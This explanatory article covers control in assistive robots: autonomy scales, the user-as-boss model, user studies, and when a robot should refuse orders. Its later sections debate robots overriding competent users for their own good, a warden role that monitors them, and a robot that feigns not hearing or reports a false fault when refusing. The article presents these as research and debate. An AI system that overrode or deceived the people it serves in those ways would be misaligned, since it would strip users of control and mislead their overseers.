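# Robot autonomy and user control in assistive robots

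## What assistive robots do and what it means to control one

An assistive robot helps a person with daily life. Some remind people to take medicine or lead them through exercises. Others fetch a glass of water, bring food to the mouth, or steady someone who is getting up from a chair. Engineers design most of them for older and disabled people. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023), a survey of the field, cites the World Health Organization's estimate that 1.3 billion people experience significant disability.

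The builders of an assistive robot must decide what it does by itself, what it leaves to a person, and which person that is. The user is the person the robot is there to help. Relatives, care workers and the manufacturer's staff are not users, even if they often give the robot orders. A carer is a relative or paid worker who looks after the user.

### Social help and physical help

In *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (2005), Feil-Seifer and Matarić defined a class of robots that help people mainly through social interaction, such as reminders, coaching, conversation and company. Most existing assistive robots moved patients' limbs or handled objects, while sociable robots were built only for the interaction itself. A socially assistive robot interacts like a sociable robot, but its purpose is to help the user make measurable progress in recovery, learning or daily routine. In stroke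 therapy, one of their examples, a therapist can coach a patient to keep using a weak arm without touching it, so a robot might be able to do the same. They also argued that a robot that makes no physical contact is much less risky and easier to test.

This class includes Paro, a furry robotic baby seal that responds to touch and sound, and Pearl, which reminds older patients about medication and appointments and uses motion sensors to detect falls. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) describes both. ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop companion for older people, is a more recent commercial example.

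Physically assistive robots help people with tasks such as moving and handling objects. RIBA has human-like arms and can move a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. Robotic arms mounted on wheelchairs pick things up for people who cannot. Stretch, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, can hold out a water bottle while someone drinks through a straw.

Use of the term "socially assistive" varies, and Gul and colleagues apply it even to RIBA. The narrower sense is more useful because social and physical help fail differently. A badly timed reminder can annoy someone or lead to a missed pill, while a badly aimed robot arm can injure them. One robot can still give both kinds of help, as Stretch does when it also prompts people to eat and exercise.

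### What is available in 2026

Single-purpose physical aids have been on the market for years. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) lists feeding and drinking robots, robotic arms, prosthetics and exoskeletons (powered frames that a person wears) among the products then on sale.

Robots that help with several household tasks are much rarer. Apart from robotic vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many older Americans have to a care robot is a speaker with a voice assistant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026). The newest Stretch robot, Stretch 4, came out in May 2026 at nearly $30,000, and a university laboratory is piloting one in a New Hampshire household.

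Care homes in China use a wider range of robots, according to *Robôs cuidadores*, Chen's report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. In one home in Jiangsu province, a waist-high robot makes rounds, checks heart rate and breathing, and reminds staff to turn bedridden residents. Elsewhere, machines wash and dry residents who cannot get to a toilet, and exoskeletons help people walk. A carer in Shaanxi told Chen that cleaning used to take more than half the day and that there is now more time to talk with residents. This account is specific, but it is not a measurement. Chen acknowledges that such robots remain uncommon in private homes, where flats are small, prices are high and the machines are awkward to operate.

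Humanoids, which have legs, arms and hands, are only now reaching homes. In October 2025 the company 1X opened orders for a 30-kilogram household humanoid at $20,000 or $499 a month (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). The company promised it would open doors, fetch items and switch off lights from the first day. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, 1X started factory production at the end of April 2026 and gave its own employees priority for the robots made in the first weeks. Some American customers could expect theirs before the end of the year.

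Figure, a rival firm, has tested its humanoids in 30 homes new to the robots. They completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, compared with 9% for a model without the firm's pretraining on human behaviour, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports. At that success rate, the robot would still often leave the bed unmade for a person who cannot make it herself.

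Other kinds of help remain in the laboratory. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a robot dog for people with limited mobility that can find its own way around but cannot yet pick things up or open doors without a human operator. Its developers worked closely with one expert operator and do not yet know how well the controls suit anyone else. Nanavati and colleagues sorted 87 studies by task and found that dressing and bathing, which many people need help with, get little research compared with feeding and getting around. Half of those studies included no disabled participants, so when a paper reports that "users" liked something, those users may not have been disabled.

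In *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025) see a significant gap between what assistive robots could do and how willing older people are to live with them for long.

### Four things that "control" can mean

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan, and act towards a goal without a human directing it. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) takes this usual definition from the robotics researcher Jenay Beer and colleagues. A robot can be more autonomous in some of these abilities than in others. For example, a guide robot for a blind person has to sense its surroundings, but it can leave decisions about turning to the person holding its handle. Researchers grade these combinations on scales from manual control to full autonomy.

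User autonomy is the user's ability to run their own life by their own choices. Wilson (2022), in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, divides it into independence, choice, control over one's surroundings, and identity, meaning the values and preferences that a person's decisions express. His example is a guide robot project whose designers included visually impaired people. They rejected a robot that would approach anyone who seemed to need guidance, because they wanted to decide for themselves whether and when to have help. Wilson admits that his four components overlap and that nobody has yet found a way to measure a robot's effect on them.

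Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, what happens. This feeling can differ from the control a person actually has. Suppose a woman steers a robotic arm towards a cup with a joystick while software corrects her aim. Engineers call this combination of a user's commands and a robot's corrections shared control or, often, shared autonomy. She may feel that she picked up the cup, though the software did half the steering. If the arm had started moving a second before she touched the joystick, her sense of agency would have been much weaker, even though the arm still picked up the cup.

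Human oversight is a person's ability to watch what the robot does, step in and stop it, and that person need not be the user. Feil-Seifer and Matarić wanted robots that existing caregivers could easily start, stop and configure, but a robot could meet that standard even if the patient had no way to switch it off. In the studies that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed, users wanted to be able to stop the robot themselves. They asked for an emergency button within reach on feeding robots, and they could halt guide robots by letting go.

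Feeding robots can also do much of their work alone while the user stays in charge. For someone who cannot raise their arms, the robot finds the food, works out how to pick up a piece and carries it to the mouth without being steered. The user chooses the bite, and in some designs when it comes, and can stop the arm. One drinking robot moves towards the face only while the user faces it or presses a sensor. *Helping People Through Space and Time* describes such a robot as "in control of its actions but subordinate to a user's goals".

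A robot with almost no autonomy does not guarantee its user any control. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person whom the participant often cannot see remotely controls some or all of the robot's speech, gestures and movements. The participant takes the robot for an independent machine, has no say over the operator and may not know that there is one. Researchers use this method because the robots cannot yet manage the task alone, but critics argue that the result is a conversation between two humans, one of whom the experimenter has deceived.

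Teleoperation means operating a robot from a distance, and either the user or an outsider can do it. 1X's NEO allows both. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive has acknowledged that remote workers will do most of the robot's work at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* points out that these workers see and hear the home through the robot. Unlike participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study, the owner knows about the operator. SMARTmania explains that the owner books each session, admits the operator by voice or phone, and can put rooms off limits, and that lights on the robot's head change colour while someone else is controlling it. The owner can also control the robot with a headset. These are the company's promises, which customers have had little chance to test.

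### Safety and trust, and what people mistake for them

A robot's actual safety depends on how often and how badly it hurts people. A feeding arm can cut or choke someone, and a guide robot can lead its user into a collision. Perceived safety is how safe the user believes and feels the robot to be, whether or not it is.

NEO's soft body and knitted suit may well make it feel harmless, and the softness should help if it bumps into someone. But it weighs 30 kilograms and stands on two legs, and the Los Angeles Times notes that a humanoid that trips is a danger to a person who cannot get out of the way. In an early press trial, NEO nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, even though a human operator was controlling it. Several studies have found that people feel more comfortable when they have more control over a robot, but comfort is evidence only of perceived safety, and human control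 does not make the robot steadier.

Trust is the user's willingness to rely on the robot when they would lose something if it failed. Someone may adore Paro, the robotic seal, without trusting it in this sense, because little depends on it. Liking a robot is also little evidence that it helps. Feil-Seifer and Matarić warned early on that a robot may appeal to a patient without helping the patient recover.

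Using a robot is no better a sign of trust. In an experiment that Gul and colleagues recount, participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science, and they regarded the robot as an extension of the researchers. At home, a person might use a robot she doubts because no human helper is available. Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the robot is at the task in hand. Miscalibrated trust leads people to rely on robots for tasks the robots do badly or to leave useful robots unused.

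### The design problem

More robot autonomy saves the user effort, and some people could get no help from a robot without it. A person with a severe motor impairment may be able to send a robot only a few slow, error-prone signals, and sending them is tiring. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) explains that directing every joint of an arm this way is often impractical. It also notes that a robot acting on its own can leave people feeling disempowered and vulnerable if it misreads what they want.

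Wilson warns more generally that the more a robot decides, the less may be left for the person to decide, and that older people may have lost some of their independence before the robot arrives. He does not conclude that robots should do as little as possible, since too little help can also leave someone unable to finish what they set out to do. In support of this, a study of feeding robots in the survey by Nanavati and colleagues found that users with more severe mobility impairments preferred more robot autonomy than users with milder ones. A robot that lifts a fork for someone who cannot lift it takes away none of her independence, but it does take some away if it also chooses her food.

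So the effort and the decisions can go to different parties and happen at different times. In another study from that survey, older adults could program a robot in advance (end-user programming), for instance to raise its tray when the microwave was on, and the robot then did so by itself. The boss-employee model is a broader division, in which the user sets the goals and can overrule or stop the robot, while the robot works out the details and reports back.

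In an invented example, a woman of 79 lives alone and has a robot leased from a company. Her daughter lives in another town. The robot reminds the woman to take her medicine, suggests exercise, fetches things she has dropped and can report a fall. She is the user, her daughter is a carer, and the company's staff can update the robot's software and, if the lease allows it, operate the robot remotely.

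Fetching is the easiest case because the user asks for her glasses, the robot works out how to reach them, and she can call it off. Reminders are harder because the robot speaks first, and she may have her own reasons for skipping a walk or even a pill. Reporting falls is harder still. A report matters most when she is on the floor and unable to give an order, so a robot that always waited for her permission would be useless then. But if it reported every stumble, it would be sending her daughter a record of her days that she never agreed to share.

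## Deciding who gives the orders: the user as boss and the robot as employee

Designers of assistive robots often aim for a boss-employee relationship between user and robot. This model consists of five commitments, and a medicine reminder is a good test of them. For the 79-year-old woman with the leased robot, they would work as follows.

1. She sets goals and leaves the motions to the robot. She does not steer it into the kitchen or write its sentences, but she does have to decide what the reminders are for. If she only wants to avoid forgetting a pill, the robot has done its job once she has heard it, even if the pill stays in the box. If she wants it to make sure that she takes every pill, it should come back and try again. A designer who assumes the second has chosen her goal for her.

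2. The robot takes the initiative only within limits she has agreed to. Olatunji and colleagues describe two ways of limiting it. A robot can suggest an activity and wait for an explicit yes, or it can announce what it is starting and carry on unless the user objects. Waiting for a yes keeps her aware of what the robot is doing but takes more conversation. Carrying on asks less of her, though she may feel that the robot is taking over. For pills, she could settle the times, the number of repeats and the rooms that are off limits once, and then let the robot speak up without asking each morning.

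3. The robot reports to her on what it did. It can tell her that it reminded her at eight and at half past, and that the pill dispenser opened the second time. It cannot tell her that she swallowed the pill. Wilson adds that a robot that can explain its behaviour gives the user a chance to correct its reasoning. If it kept quiet because it took her to be asleep, she can tell it that she often sits with her eyes closed.

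4. The robot asks when it is unsure. Suppose the dispenser compartment is empty and she says she has not had her pill. Another reminder could lead to a double dose, and silence could mean a missed one. The robot should tell her about the mismatch and, if she cannot remember, offer to ring the pharmacist.

5. She can overrule the robot or dismiss it. She can skip today's pill, move the reminder to lunchtime, stop the reminders for good or send the robot back. If only her daughter can change the settings, the daughter is the boss.

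Some people who expect to work alongside robots also describe a relationship much like that of boss and employee. Retzer and Niessen (2026) interviewed 20 workers in hospitality, manufacturing and care, half of them in care, for *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*. One care worker wanted a robot that does nothing between orders: "I give orders, he has to respond, he has to report back". Another wanted it to think for itself but obey when the worker spoke. Most interviewees, though, would let the robot carry out a task alone once a human had chosen it. Retzer and Niessen place this preference near the level of automation at which the machine tells the human what it did only if asked. Interviewees in care also wanted a reliable record of everything the robot did during a shift. A manufacturing worker wanted humans involved in everything at first, with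 the robot gaining freedom as it proved itself, roughly as an employer treats a new hire.

None of the 20 staff had relevant experience of working with robots, so these are only their expectations. In a care home, a robot could be a perfect employee to the workers and still leave the resident with no say in what it does.

Most participants in *Ethical Design of a Robot Platform for Disabled Employees* imagined a manager controlling the robot and had not considered that this might make the employees feel watched. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older people who had met a humanoid robot rated control over it and the ability to switch it off more highly than caregivers did. Earlier studies cited in that paper found that caregivers disagreed about whether an older person should be in charge of the robot at all, mainly because they worried about safety.

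### People who already employ their helpers

Some disabled people already have this arrangement with human assistants. In user-controlled personal assistance, the disabled person chooses the assistants and directs their work. In Norway, people under 67 can apply for it. Its purpose is to let disabled people take part in society on equal terms.

In the summer of 2022, 18 Norwegians with physical disabilities met in four focus groups to talk about having a robot at home. Eleven of them had assistants of this kind. They were between 18 and 77 years old and had conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and muscular dystrophy. Halfway through, they watched three short films of EVE, a 180-centimetre-tall humanoid robot on wheels, doing jobs such as putting away groceries and cooking.

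Many of the participants' hopes concerned timing. One had help with a shower once a week and wanted to shower whenever they liked; another had help twice a week and would have liked it four or five times. People planned outings around their assistants' hours, and one man had cancelled plans because carers never came. A robot that was always in the house could let them do things on impulse. Participants who needed the most help were willing to give a robot the widest range of tasks, although those with the most complex needs were less willing to let it help with showering and toileting.

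Being the boss was also tiring. Some participants felt that, as employers, they owed their assistants an interesting day, and two felt that they were at work themselves from the moment an assistant arrived. One could not settle down to office work while the assistant sat idle, but would not have minded an idle robot. Another hardly ever asked an assistant to scratch an itch or pass one more crisp, because these jobs seemed too trivial to give to a person. An interviewee in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* also felt pressure to be pleasant around assistants, and expected to relax more easily with a robot.

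Part of the robot's appeal is that, unlike an employee, it does not get bored and its owner owes it no conversation. Designers can spoil this by making the robot sigh when its owner ignores it or thank her warmly for every task, since this may bring back the feeling of having staff in the house.

Human assistants are still much better than robots at taking orders. Several participants with spinal cord injuries talk their carers through catheter and bowel care, which varies slightly from day to day. They did not trust a robot to follow such instructions, and they feared injury. Most participants preferred to give a robot spoken commands, but one doubted that it would understand someone wearing a breathing mask at night, which would limit that user's control over it.

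Most participants disliked the idea of an outsider looking into their homes through the robot's cameras, though they would accept remote help in an emergency or when nothing else was available. One suggested that the assistants they already employed could operate the robot from their own homes on evening shifts, so that the user could keep choosing the staff. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey, gives some support to this wariness of outside operators. It compared a fully autonomous robot, one that the user programs, one that a third party operates and one that the user controls entirely. Users could keep their sense of agency if they programmed the robot themselves instead of relying on a third party to control it. Their preferences also depended on the risk of the task and how much they trusted the outside operator.

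The Norwegian participants had only seen films of EVE, none of which showed care tasks. All of them were willing to try a robot at home, even an unfinished one. Designers can conclude that the idea appeals to participants, but nobody in the groups had experience of managing a robot every day.

### Butlers welcome, masters not

Older people who need less help also like the idea of a servant, but they worry more about losing control to it. Justin Walden, S. Shyam Sundar and two colleagues interviewed 45 people aged 65 to 95 at a senior centre in Pennsylvania. Penn State's account of the study, *Senior citizens may accept robot helpers, but fear robot masters*, reports that they felt most comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers. They thought robots could help with physical tasks, information and social contact, but they wanted to be sure they would have complete control over any interaction.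 Sundar concluded that they wanted robots to be passive and non-confrontational. The researchers suspected that films and other media had shaped these attitudes, since most people have never used a robot. If so, experience could change them in either direction.

In 2005, Kerstin Dautenhahn and colleagues asked in a paper's title whether a robot companion should be a friend, an assistant or a butler. Deutsch, Erel and colleagues (2019), in *Home Robotic Devices for Older Adults*, cite that work as evidence that people prefer a robot that is like an appliance and helps with specific tasks. They then asked 30 people aged 67 to 90 what they preferred. All 30 lived at home and had no cognitive impairment, and most needed no outside help. In their living rooms, they watched short videos of six devices, including ElliQ reminding a woman to take her medicine and a human-sized robot making popcorn.

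The researchers sorted 496 comments. Practical help drew 47 comments in favour and two against, while robots that act unprompted drew nine in favour and 16 against. People objected because they wanted to stay independent and in control, and did not want robots to pretend to be something they are not or to replace them in activities that mattered to them. In six comments, participants rejected a robot that tells people what to do or reminds them of things, and a man of 87 pointed out that he could use pen and paper. In seven, however, participants asked for help with remembering. Because the figures count comments rather than people, talkative participants have more weight than quiet ones, but the figures still show that healthy older people disagree about reminders.

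The boss-employee model assumes that users are glad to delegate, but some fear being replaced. An 86-year-old woman thought that a robot would leave her sitting all day giving orders, and that this would be the end of her. She wanted to keep doing things herself for as long as she could. The Norwegians, who already relied on other people for many everyday tasks, saw delegating to a robot as a way to get some of their freedom back. A designer therefore has to ask which tasks the user wants to keep before asking how she would like to hand over the rest.

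Deutsch and colleagues recommend giving the user a part in the task even when the robot could do all of it. For instance, the robot could subtly signal that it has a suggestion and let the user decide whether to hear it now. They also prefer robots with a single function, so that a person could buy help with cleaning without also getting a machine that supervises her pills. They argue that letting users switch off unwanted functions would not be enough, because their participants were quick to reject a device that implied they were failing. In the boss-and-employee model, this is like hiring a cleaner instead of a live-in butler. The drawback is that the user would need several machines, and these participants disliked anything that took up space.

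*Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, a survey about robots and nutrition, found that older respondents accepted reminders about meals and drinks less often than younger ones did, while the two groups hardly differed on diet advice and monitoring. To explain why reminders in particular annoy people, the paper draws on politeness theory, in which everyone tries to protect a public self-image. A reminder can feel like an order from the robot to its boss, which threatens that image. A secretary can remind her boss of appointments without seeming to take charge because he asked her to and can tell her to stop. This is why the second and fifth commitments matter so much for pills.

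### Tool, pet, carer or warden

Employee is only one of the roles a robot could have. Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026), in *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, identified four others from interviews with 13 people aged 60 to 70. Each participant sat in a simulated living room and interacted with two of four devices: a voice with no body (House), an Alexa speaker, a robotic cat (Kitty) and a humanoid (Ziggy). All four had the same abilities. For example, participants could ask whether they had taken their asthma medicine. The devices also spoke without being asked, in one scene about how often the participant went to the bathroom.

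The researchers sorted the reactions by whether the person would tolerate a social or emotional relationship with the device and whether the device seemed to protect or reduce the user's autonomy.

| Role | Relationship with the device | User autonomy | Devices that people saw this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Unwanted | Protected | Alexa, House |
| Pet | Welcome | Protected | Kitty, Alexa |
| Carer | Welcome | Reduced | Kitty, Ziggy |
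| Warden | Unwanted | Reduced | Ziggy, House |

Every device appears twice, so neither its body nor its abilities determined its role. One woman described Ziggy as a remote carer with her best interests at heart. Another found it threatening because she could not tell what it would do next, and she wanted a lot of control over how proactive a device was. With 13 participants and sessions of about 76 minutes, the study cannot show how common each reaction is, or whether someone who saw a device as a warden would see it as a pet after a month. It does suggest that people can take the same reminder as help or as supervision.

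In this scheme, the employee is the role closest to a tool, since the user stays in charge and owes it no affection. There is a good case for making the robot purely a tool that acts only on request, because it could not nag or surprise anyone. In *Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot*, 475 nursing students rated the idea of the robot as a useful device, with no interaction beyond its use, at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the robot as assistant and 3.3 for the robot as companion. These were the views of future professionals, who also doubted that older people were ready to deal with robots at all. However, a robot that acts only on request cannot remind a woman to take her pills if she forgets to ask about them.

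A robot can also appeal as a pet or companion. Deutsch and colleagues counted 22 comments in favour of social abilities and six against, and many participants liked having something to communicate with. However, they disliked robots whose main purpose was company, and some found the idea insulting. Pemberton and colleagues found that a playful, pet-like device made people more willing to accept constant monitoring and data collection. This is an advantage if the monitoring is useful and the user has chosen it, but people may also let a device that records them into their home because it is cute.

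Some users want a robot that pushes them. A person recovering from a stroke may know that she will stop exercising if nobody insists. A robot coach fits the boss-and-employee model as long as the user has hired it, just as people hire human trainers to order them about and can dismiss them when they have had enough. The robot may then be quite demanding, because it is carrying out her earlier decision. None of the workers in Retzer and Niessen's interviews described a robot that tries to persuade people, possibly because they assumed that robots would have no social aims of their own. A robot coach therefore has to make its role plain at the start. Jenkins and Draper (2015) stress that care robots need clearly defined roles. Without them, a user might not know whether the robot's friendly question about her morning is small talk or a check on her exercises.

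Hardly anyone would ask for a robot that acts as a warden, but there are serious reasons for having one. Monitoring could reveal that a person has stopped taking heart medicine before she ends up in hospital. Jenkins and Draper discuss robots that check whether older people follow their treatment and whether carers follow professional guidelines. They conclude that a robot may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. For example, a woman who misses her pills for a month may have to move into a care home, where she would have far fewer choices. The argument's weakness is that the restriction is certain, while the later benefit is only predicted. A robot that records only when a pill dispenser opens has little basis for that prediction.

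### Where the comparison breaks down

An employee can quit, complain or join a union. These rights protect the worker and also limit what a boss can get done, since people refuse dangerous or degrading work. A robot has no such rights and no interests to protect. If there are orders it should not carry out, someone has to identify them in advance and build those limits into the machine.

Robots also differ from human assistants in who is responsible for harm. A human assistant who injures a visitor on the user's instructions shares the blame. *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions* repeats a question from the ethicists Sharkey and Sharkey about who is accountable when a robot obeys an older person's command and someone gets hurt. As long as the manufacturer might be held accountable, it has a reason to restrict what the user can order, whether or not the restriction is good for her.

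The biggest difference between a human assistant and a robot is that the human normally answers to one employer, while the robot also obeys its maker. *The Social Triad Model* adds a third party to the user and the robot, the deployer, who puts the robot to work. A robot can follow all of its user's orders and still serve the deployer. In a story told by one of the study's participants, nursing robots complain in the staff room that they cannot work efficiently because the nurse keeps talking to patients. The robots had brought management's demand for efficiency onto the ward. The study also raises the concern that a deployer can use the robot to monitor the person it works with.

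A leased robot is more like an agency worker than a direct employee. The agency trains the worker, sets the rules and can recall him, while the client tells him what to do each day. This arrangement can work well if the client knows the agency's rules. The 79-year-old woman would need to know what the company can see, which orders the company has told the robot to refuse, and whether an update can change either without her agreement. Her daughter also has a claim to be heard if she pays for the lease.

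The right to dismiss an assistant gives the user real power only if she has someone or something else to turn to. A user with several assistants can let one go. But two of the Norwegian participants had applied unsuccessfully for personal assistance, and others wanted more hours than their municipality would give them. If a robot filled those hours, sending it away would mean going without help.

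### When the robot should refuse

Good employees sometimes decline an order, and a robot will have to do so too, if only because it cannot do everything. A robot that cannot open a jar should say so before it tries. Sometimes the robot only needs to postpone a request. In Retzer and Niessen's example, a restaurant robot carrying a tray of food turns down a child's invitation to play and offers to come back later.

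Orders about medicine are harder cases. Suppose the woman tells the robot to stop reminding her about today's pill. To obey, the robot only has to stay quiet. It may tell her once why the pill matters, in case she has confused it with another, but if it keeps pressing her after that, it is no longer acting as her employee. Now suppose she asks for a second dose an hour after the first. To obey, the robot would have to take part in harming her. It should question the order and tell her that the dispenser has already opened this morning, because she may have forgotten.

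If she insists, the two sides disagree about what the robot should do. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, argues that assistive robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically, that is, override people for their own good. Her example is ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a home robot for older people who are not dependent on care. On Jenkins and Draper's view, a refusal now could be acceptable if it preserved more of the woman's freedom later. Liedo's rule is easier to implement and harder to abuse, but it covers only competent users, and a confused request for a second dose may be the first sign that a user's competence has changed.

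The effect of a refusal also depends on the user's disability. If a robot refuses to fetch a woman's pills and she can walk to the cabinet, she can get them herself. If she cannot get out of bed, she has to go without them unless someone else helps. The same rule therefore takes the most control from users who already have the least. This is a strong reason to keep refusals narrow and to give users who depend on the robot a quick way to reach a human who can help.

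She can also set a limit in advance, while she is thinking clearly. For example, she could tell the robot never to bring her a second dose of a particular drug without a call to the pharmacist, whatever she says at the time. If the robot later refused her, it would be following her own order. This provides some of the protection Jenkins and Draper want without letting anyone else decide for her. It works only if she understood the arrangement when she made it and can still undo it when she is calmer.

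How a robot refuses also matters. Retzer and Niessen cite experiments on assertive robots whose goals conflicted with a person's. People could respond well to humour, or to an explanation of what the robot was trying to do, if it suited the situation. That research is about how a robot should disagree, and does not show that a person would accept a refusal about her own medicine. The other evidence suggests some resistance. The older people in Pennsylvania wanted robots that avoid confrontation, and none of Retzer and Niessen's 20 workers expected a robot to negotiate. The robot should at least refuse openly. If it acts as if it has not heard, or reports a fault that does not exist, the user will try to get it repaired when she needs to know that it has refused, and on whose instructions.

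## Choosing how much the robot does alone, task by task

People who build assistive robots have to decide, task by task, what the robot may do without asking. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* cites an earlier complaint that researchers do not adequately justify the level of autonomy they choose.

A designer can start by splitting one task into sensing, planning and acting, and deciding whether the user, the robot or both will do each part. The designer then adjusts these decisions for how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and what the user can do herself.

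To fetch a pair of dropped glasses, someone has to find them (sensing), choose a route and a grip (planning), and go and pick them up (acting). A medicine reminder has the same three parts. The robot checks the clock and the pill dispenser, decides whether to speak, and speaks. Speaking is easy, so nearly all the mistakes a robot can make with a reminder are in the decision. With the glasses, hardly anyone minds which route the robot takes, but it may fail to see them or roll over them. A single autonomy setting for the whole robot would therefore suit one of these tasks badly.

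### Ten levels of robot autonomy

In 2014 Beer, Fisk and Rogers arranged the possible answers on a scale of ten levels. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Senses | Plans | Acts | Fetching the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Human | Human | Human | She picks them up herself |
| 2. Teleoperation | Both | Human | Both | She drives the robot from her chair, watching its camera picture |
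| 3. Assisted teleoperation | Both | Human | Both | She drives, and the robot brakes before it hits the bed |
| 4. Batch processing | Both | Human | Robot | She sets out the steps in advance and the robot carries them out |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Robot | The robot offers two ways of doing it and she picks one |
| 6. Shared control with human initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot does the job, and she redirects it if it struggles |
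| 7. Shared control with robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot does the job and asks her if it gets stuck |
| 8. Executive control | Robot | Both | Robot | She says "find my glasses" and the robot works out the rest |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot | The robot does everything while she watches, ready to stop it |
| 10. Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | The robot notices the glasses and returns them unprompted |

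At levels 6 and 7, "shared control" means that the user and the robot share the planning. Engineers usually use the term for blending the user's steering with the robot's, which is closer to level 3.

A higher level does not always mean less human oversight. At level 9, the human watches the robot more closely than at level 8, although the robot does more of the planning. Levels 5 to 7 give the human and the robot the same roles and differ only in who points out that the plan needs changing.

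The three columns also leave out authority. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in medical care, recommends describing a system on four dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can overrule the system and remains accountable. The last matters at home too. Two robots might both find a pill bottle, plan a route and deliver it without help. They would earn the same level, but if the woman chose the delivery time for one and the leasing company chose it for the other, only the first would be working for her.

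### Adjusting for risk, reversibility and the user's abilities

The scale describes the options but doesn't show which one suits a given task. Beer, Fisk and Rogers advise designers to consider a task's complexity and risk, which can favour different levels of autonomy. Claire Yang and her colleagues, in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, give the example of organising medicine bottles. The job is simple, but a mix-up could be dangerous, so its simplicity is a poor reason to leave it to the robot.

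People judge a task's risk largely by whether its mistakes can be undone. *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality* (Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2019) summarises a questionnaire study in which people generally rated tasks as highly critical if mistakes were permanent or hard to correct. One example was cooking rice, which turns into porridge if the amount of water is wrong. People also rated a task as more critical if it was the robot's main purpose, so cleaning is more critical for a robotic vacuum cleaner than for a companion robot that sometimes cleans.

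*Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) describes a study in which participants played household robots and chose how independently to work. For easy jobs they mostly chose full autonomy. Putting toys away and throwing out rubbish took similar physical ability, yet some players switched to partial autonomy for the rubbish because a human sometimes had to confirm that an object was rubbish. A robot also has more reason to ask before throwing something out because a letter binned by mistake may soon be gone, while a misplaced toy is easy to move.

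A user's abilities can be a reason to give the robot more autonomy or less. Earlier research found that people with severe mobility impairments may want a feeding robot to do more by itself because steering it would exhaust them. But a designer should also consider whether the user can tell what the robot is about to do and stop it in time. A person who is deaf may miss a spoken warning from the next room, and someone who speaks slowly after a stroke may need longer to object than the robot takes to act. If the robot does more alone, it also needs to give these users more notice before it acts.

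### Robot autonomy and human control can both be high

Many autonomy scales divide a fixed amount of involvement between human and robot, so that 90% for the human leaves 10% for the robot. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reject the assumption that the total is fixed. They reviewed 500 papers and found that 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy. In 178 of these, autonomy meant the extent to which the robot runs without a human operator, which Kim et al. call operational autonomy. Another 238 papers used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot".

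Their taxonomy separates six forms of autonomy. Besides operational autonomy, it includes intentional autonomy, the extent to which the robot pursues a goal that it represents internally. A robot that wanders at random has high operational autonomy, because nobody is steering it, but no intentional autonomy. Shared autonomy is the extent to which the human and the robot both pursue goals while the robot runs. Non-deterministic autonomy is how much of the robot's behaviour nobody has specified before it starts. Cognitive autonomy covers reasoning and deciding, and physical autonomy covers movement and power supply.

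Human involvement and the robot's own goal-directed activity can vary separately, so both can be high at once. Kim and colleagues give the example of a drone swarm that does a great deal while a human operator stays closely involved. In a home, the user could choose a cup, watch the arm and stop it when she likes, while the robot finds the cup, plans the grip and lifts it. A simple remote-controlled robot also keeps her closely involved, but it does only what she steers it to do.

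The taxonomy also helps explain some contradictory findings. One study found that people trusted a robot more when it was more autonomous, and another found that they trusted it less. Kim and her co-authors think both may be right, because the first appears to have looked at the robot's freedom from human intervention and the second at its cognitive abilities.

They present a way of sorting concepts, but do not test whether people feel more in control when both quantities are high. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to measure non-deterministic autonomy. Close involvement also takes attention, so a tired or ill user who has to watch every movement of a capable robot keeps control but gets little rest.

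User programming partly avoids this problem by moving her involvement earlier. If she specifies on Sunday how the robot should water the plants, it can work all week without her. In the taxonomy's terms, the robot has high operational autonomy and low non-deterministic autonomy.

### Waiting for a yes, or going ahead unless she says no

Two settings lie between a robot that only follows commands and one that acts without consulting the user. In action by consent, the robot waits for the user's approval before it acts. In action by exception, it announces a step and carries it out unless the user objects. Olatunji and colleagues place both at a medium level of autonomy.

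The choice between consent and exception matters most when the user does not respond, perhaps because she is asleep, in the bath or without her hearing aid. A robot that needs her consent will then do nothing, while one that works by exception will act. A designer can ask whether acting or not acting would be worse if she never answered. A robot should wait for a yes before throwing out old newspapers, because the papers can stay another day and she may want one of them. A robot that has detected a fall should act unless she objects.

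When the robot works by exception, it announces an action and proceeds unless the user objects. This gives her control only if the announcement reaches her, the pause is long enough for her to respond, and she has a way to object that works for her, such as a button if her speech is weak. Without these, the robot is in effect fully autonomous.

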